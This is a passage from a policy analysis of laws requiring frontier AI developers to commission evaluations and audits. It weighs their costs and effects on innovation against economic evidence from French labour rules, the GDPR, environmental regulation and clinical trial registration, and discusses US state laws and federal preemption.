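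Finally, the audits may be going unchecked. A law could require that a different team recheck a random sample of audits using the original data, and that a public archive keep the old versions of every report. Rechecks also help regulators interpret the fault rate. If the original auditors find faults in 5 of 100 products and the second team finds them in 30 of the same 100, the regulator learns that the auditors are missing most of the faults.

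## Costs and effects on innovation

Companies need money, time and skilled staff to comply with an evaluation law, even when the evaluations lead them to find and fix faults. The NTIA still thought that "governance to foster robust evaluations could abet AI development".

The word "could" makes this claim only a possibility, and "governance" includes much more than legal duties, although the preceding sentence is about legal requirements. The NTIA's footnote cites Chowdhury's *Submitted Written Testimony* (2023), which uses "governance" for everything from norms and codes of conduct to regulation.

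Chowdhury, who had founded an AI auditing startup and led an ethics team at Twitter, told a House committee that people feel comfortable driving fast because they can stop the car. In Chowdhury's experience, according to the testimony, good governance had contributed to more innovative products, but the testimony includes no figures. Chowdhury asked Congress for outside access to models, money and legal protection for independent testers, and new oversight bodies, but did not ask it to make developers commission audits.

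A legal requirement to evaluate AI systems takes time from every developer, including those whose systems are already safe, and developers can't choose when it applies. To judge whether they would gain more than they lose, we need to know how the gains would come about.

### How a requirement could help developers

Chowdhury's main argument is that buyers will pay more for trustworthy models. Suppose a hospital would pay $2 million for a model that reliably gives safe advice on medicines and $1 million for one that doesn't. Making the model reliable costs its developer $600,000. If the hospital can't tell which kind it is buying and thinks both are equally likely, it will offer $1.5 million for either.

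| | Careful developer keeps | Careless developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital can't tell them apart | $0.9 million | $1.5 million |
| The hospital trusts an evaluation | $1.4 million | $1 million |

A careless developer earns more than a careful one when there is no trustworthy evaluation. A trustworthy evaluation reverses this, as long as it costs the careful developer less than $400,000 per sale.

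The argument that evaluations earn buyers' trust works best when the fault would harm the buyer. A hospital cares a lot about bad advice on medicines, but it gains very little if the model refuses to help a stranger make a virus. Buyers' trust is therefore a weak reason to expect developers to profit from the frontier laws, which mostly concern harm to people who never bought the model. It is also a weak reason to make evaluations mandatory, because a developer with good results can publish them without a law.

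A law could help more by setting the same tests for every developer. If one developer reports a 92% refusal rate on its own questions and another reports 88% on different ones, buyers can't tell from those rates which model is safer. With a shared test, a little-known developer could show that its model is better. But the American laws let developers write their own frameworks, and the FRONTIER Act would let verifiers choose their own methods, so neither guarantees results that buyers can compare.

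A requirement can also protect developers that test their models from losing customers to rivals that don't. Suppose two companies are about to release competing models, and a proper evaluation would take each of them four weeks. If only one company tests, the other can sign up customers for a month without competition. Both may skip the test, even if each would happily do it as long as the other did too. A requirement that covers both companies solves this problem, but a competitor that is abroad or below the compute threshold could still skip the test and release its model first.

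Some developers seem to accept this reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed Illinois's audit law, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The audit applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so a desire for rules that smaller rivals can't afford doesn't explain the endorsements very well.

Finally, demand for evaluations could produce more evaluators and better tools. Chowdhury complained in 2023 that few people had the skills to audit algorithms and that technology companies often hired those who did. Opponents of the Illinois law, including the trade groups NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), called the audits premature because certified auditors, methods and agreed safety standards didn't exist yet. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that the audits don't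 start until 2028 and that the law will encourage people to help create the missing auditors, methods and standards.

More demand should also make each evaluation cheaper. If a set of virology tests costs $5 million to develop, an evaluator who uses it in ten evaluations has to recover only $500,000 from each, instead of the whole amount from one client. Evaluators can only make these savings if they can reuse their tests, which is harder when developers can see the questions.

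### What an audit costs

The most common objection is that an audit costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. Suppose an annual audit costs $3 million. A developer that just meets the FRONTIER Act's lower spending threshold, $1 billion over 36 months, spends about $333 million a year on AI. The audit would add 0.9% to that spending, compared with 15% for a company that spends $20 million a year.

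The $3 million figure is an assumption. The NTIA reports that the US Chamber of Commerce, which opposed mandatory audits, estimated a cost of "hundreds of thousands of dollars". The table uses $500,000 to represent that range.

| Developer's AI spending | Average per year | $3 million audit | $500,000 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion over 36 months | $3.3 billion | 0.09% | 0.015% |
| $1 billion over 36 months | $333 million | 0.9% | 0.15% |
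| $60 million over 36 months | $20 million | 15% | 2.5% |

The Chamber's 2023 estimate covered AI audits in general and was made before anyone had to audit a frontier developer, but it is still plausible for a single focused assessment. METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people working for about eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of work for one person. A licensed verifier that worked with a developer all year and ran its own tests would cost much more.

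Other commenters told the NTIA that audits cost little compared with developing a system, while some said the price varies widely with the size of the company and the complexity of its data. Hugging Face attributed the cost to data, computing power, and technical, legal and social expertise. Commenters also suggested ways to reduce it. A shared standards board could save each auditor from writing its own standards. Auditors could run specific queries on a dataset without obtaining all of it, and could build on the developer's internal assessments. Trade associations or the government could help companies comply.

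The company that spends $20 million would not have to pay for an audit under the FRONTIER Act or the Illinois law. The cost of an audit is therefore a good reason to exempt small companies, as legislators have already done, but not the largest ones.

### Delays, staff and fixed methods

Delay can cost a large developer far more than the evaluation fee. In the earlier example of a company with $30 billion in revenue, a virology evaluation cost $2 million, but the four-week delay cost $98 million in lost profit. Halving the delay would save the company $49 million, which strengthens the case for letting evaluators start before training ends. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of the cost of delay by letting developers release a model before their verifier has tested it.

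Audits also take up the time of the developer's own experts. If a safety team has 25 people and five of them spend the year answering auditors' questions, the team loses a fifth of its capacity to fix problems. The company can try to hire more people, but qualified people are scarce and auditors are trying to hire them too. If the five would have run the same tests and kept the same records anyway, the law reduces the team's capacity very little.

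A law that names a particular test could force developers to keep running it after it is outdated, in addition to the better test they use to find out what their models can do. Most current rules avoid naming particular tests. But when rules are vague, a developer that doesn't know what a verifier will accept may test too much, or delay a release until its lawyers are comfortable. Officials can reduce this uncertainty by publishing examples of acceptable evaluations without making them compulsory.

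### Evidence from French firms and European apps

Evaluation laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on frontier AI developers, but research on older regulation shows which of these costs tend to occur.

Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French firms near a legal threshold of 50 employees. Firms that reach the threshold must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and take on other duties. An earlier version of the research covered more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank.

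To look for the threshold's effect, the economists first compared firms of different sizes and found that the share that innovated dropped sharply just below 50 employees. This could have had other causes, so they then looked at what happened when demand grew in the foreign markets where a firm already sold its products. Growing demand usually leads firms to innovate more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

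Using these results in a model of the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules acted like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced innovation by about 5.7%. That would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The losses were all in incremental patents. Their explanation is that a firm that will cross the threshold anyway wants a success big enough to make crossing worthwhile.

The 5.7% figure doesn't apply to AI evaluation, because French labor law affects a whole economy, while frontier AI laws affect a handful of companies. The study also doesn't measure what workers gained. But a developer planning a training run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations would have a similar reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^25, just below a 10^26 threshold. Unlike a French firm that stops hiring, the developer could keep improving its model with better training methods, so the threshold might reduce innovation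 very little and still leave a dangerous model outside the law. Adding duties gradually would weaken the incentive to stop just below the threshold.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had no such exemption for small app makers, and its effects look much worse. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019 and found that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and that new arrivals fell by half. Using a model of the market, the paper estimated that the benefit to consumers fell by about a third in the long run.

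The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40% after the law took effect. The losses therefore went beyond bad or abandoned apps. The summary also reports that apps became less intrusive, so the law achieved part of its purpose.

The GDPR may also have discouraged American investment in EU startups. A chart in NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) shows American investors' monthly deals in EU startups falling from around 80 to 50, and their deals in American startups rising from 200 in 2014 to about 350 after the law took effect. The chart alone can't show how much of this the law caused, because American startups may have become more attractive for other reasons.

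Many apps come from one person or a very small company, for whom a few weeks of legal work can be too much. The app study is therefore strong evidence against imposing frontier-style evaluations on every AI startup, but much weaker evidence against imposing them on a company that spends billions of dollars a year.

### When regulation encourages innovation

The NTIA's optimism resembles the Porter hypothesis in environmental economics. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed regulation leads companies to innovate, and that the innovation can pay for some or all of the cost of complying. Economists distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, in which companies innovate more, from a strong version, in which they also become more competitive.

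The weak version has better support. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combined 58 papers and found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation. The strong version is more doubtful. In a study by Paul Lanoie and colleagues, described in *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (2024), regulation raised companies' research spending but had a negative net effect on their business performance. Cohen and Tubb (2018) reviewed 103 publications in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* and wrote that the field had little consensus on how far such innovation makes companies more profitable.

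By analogy, a duty to evaluate AI would probably lead to better tests, better safeguards and more companies that sell them. This is the weak version, and it would be worthwhile. The NTIA's claim that governance could help AI development as a whole is closer to the strong version. A factory can recover some of its costs when a cleaner process wastes less fuel. A developer benefits similarly if a test reveals a fault that would have annoyed customers, but not if the test only confirms that the model won't help with a weapon.

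### Registering tests in advance

Clinical trial registration is an example of a cheaper kind of requirement. Researchers now usually register their trials publicly and state beforehand what they will measure. This makes it harder to measure ten outcomes and publish only the one with a favorable result.

*Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* examined 486 published trials, 425 of which had results that could be classed as favorable or unfavorable. Among those 425, 31 of the 35 unregistered trials (89%) reported a favorable main result, compared with 251 of the 390 registered trials (64%). The unregistered group is small, and researchers who don't register trials may differ in other ways from those who do.

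*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, when the main American registry opened, 17 of 30 trials showed a significant benefit. Only 2 of the 25 later trials did. Registration may explain part of the fall, but so may other changes, such as better ordinary treatment for patients in the comparison groups.

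*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, however, found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favor the drug as unregistered ones. It suggests that companies may have registered the trials they expected to go well. Companies should therefore have to register every trial and report its results, so that they can't register selectively.

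An AI developer could register its refusal test by sending the regulator the questions, the number of runs and the scoring method before the test starts. If it had registered all five runs from the earlier example, it would have to report their average refusal rate of 87.4% and couldn't publish only the 92%. Filling in the form might take a day and wouldn't delay the release.

Fewer favorable results would not mean less innovation. A heart drug that only appeared to work was never an advance, and doctors are better off knowing that. A developer that learns its new safeguard does nothing can also stop spending money on it. Accurate tests help developers choose what to build next, which is probably the best support for Chowdhury's argument.

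### Early evidence on the EU's AI rules

*Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) uses 4.7 million European patent applications to study the GDPR, the EU's climate program and the AI Act. EU patents in the regulated field did not fall in absolute terms after any of the three. After the GDPR, patents for privacy technology grew by 23% in the EU and 47% in the United States. But those with applicants or inventors in several countries, which the paper treats as a sign of quality, grew faster in the EU (71%) than in the United States (44%).

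One paper compared AI patents in 2021, the year the European Commission proposed the AI Act, with the average for 2016 to 2020. They rose by 98% in the EU and 79% in the United States. These increases are very weak evidence about the Act's effect on innovation, because no developer had to evaluate anything under it until years after 2021.

Tomić and Dragičević also built an imaginary EU from a weighted mix of the United States, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland to estimate what would have happened without the proposal. The real EU did slightly better, but when they repeated the exercise for 11 other countries, they found that a difference this size could easily arise by chance. The EU was also subsidizing chips and AI research at the time, so it is hard to credit or blame regulation. Patents are also a poor measure of frontier AI, because developers keep many of their best methods secret.

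*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a paper from the International Monetary Fund, studied share prices around the announcement of the proposed EU AI Act in April 2021. Companies with both a larger presence in the EU and faster hiring for AI jobs had higher returns. The effect was stronger for companies that worked on high-risk AI or had experience with compliance, and company size and lobbying did not explain it.

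The paper's explanation is that knowing how to deal with EU rules became more valuable. This supports the idea that regulation can reward companies that are good at complying. It also supports the critics, since a startup with a better model but no expertise in EU rules would have benefited less. Share prices reflect what investors expected each company to earn, so they can't show whether the whole industry would innovate more or less.

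### State laws and federal preemption

In the United States, much of the argument about costs concerns having to follow many laws at once. Federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, would avoid this. President Trump declared in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI, and he issued an executive order to promote one the next month (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

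Supporters of a single federal standard have two good arguments. The first is that a model is the same in every state, so 50 audits would mostly repeat the same work. The second is that a disaster would not be confined to one state. When Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June, they wrote that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). On this view, people in a state without an AI law deserve the same protection as people in Illinois.

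The largest published estimate of the savings is less persuasive. S&P Global (2025) reports an analysis by the CCIA, a group that opposed Illinois's law, which found that a 10-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion. That estimate covers all state AI rules, and evaluation would be a small part of it. Even if ten developers each paid for a separate $3 million audit in all 50 states every year, they would spend $15 billion over ten years. The real figure is far lower, since only Illinois requires such an audit and the other state frontier laws are similar enough for a developer to reuse most of its work.

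Opponents of preemption worry that Congress will override state laws and put little in their place. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. The draft's three-year preemption clause might have displaced the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, but it would have left in place general laws and rules on how companies use a model after release. The federal duties would also have expired after three years.

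States can also try ideas before Congress adopts them. New York's legislators passed an audit requirement, then dropped it after negotiations in which, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, industry had a lot of influence. Illinois kept its requirement. If Congress had stopped states from regulating AI in 2025, the federal draft would have had no Illinois audit requirement to build on. The center also expects a patchwork of state laws to pressure Congress to pass a strong national law.

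So far, Congress has refused to preempt state AI laws without a federal replacement. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill, according to the law firm Proskauer. In December, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said the annual defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

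The president can't preempt state AI laws alone. An executive order directs federal agencies but doesn't repeal state laws, and an agency can override them only with power that Congress has given it. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Jung, who works for the think tank TechFreedom, concludes that preemption will need a compromise between the parties.

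The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act would prevent a patchwork of state rules by setting one national standard for transparency, audits and reports on catastrophic risk. In return for uniform rules, the largest developers would face stricter scrutiny than any state now requires. The exchange fails for developers below the compute threshold, which would be exempt from state rules without taking on the federal duties.

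Congress could fix this by preempting state rules for a developer only after an equivalent federal duty takes effect for it. Otherwise, states could not introduce a similar assessment requirement while the largest developers waited for officials to license a verifier.

Congress could instead set a minimum standard and let states go further. This would protect people if the federal rules were weak, but developers might again face several different audits. To keep the cost down, states could accept one audit report for all the requirements they share and ask the auditor to add a few pages on any others. Developers would then pay for most of the work only once, and states could still try new requirements.
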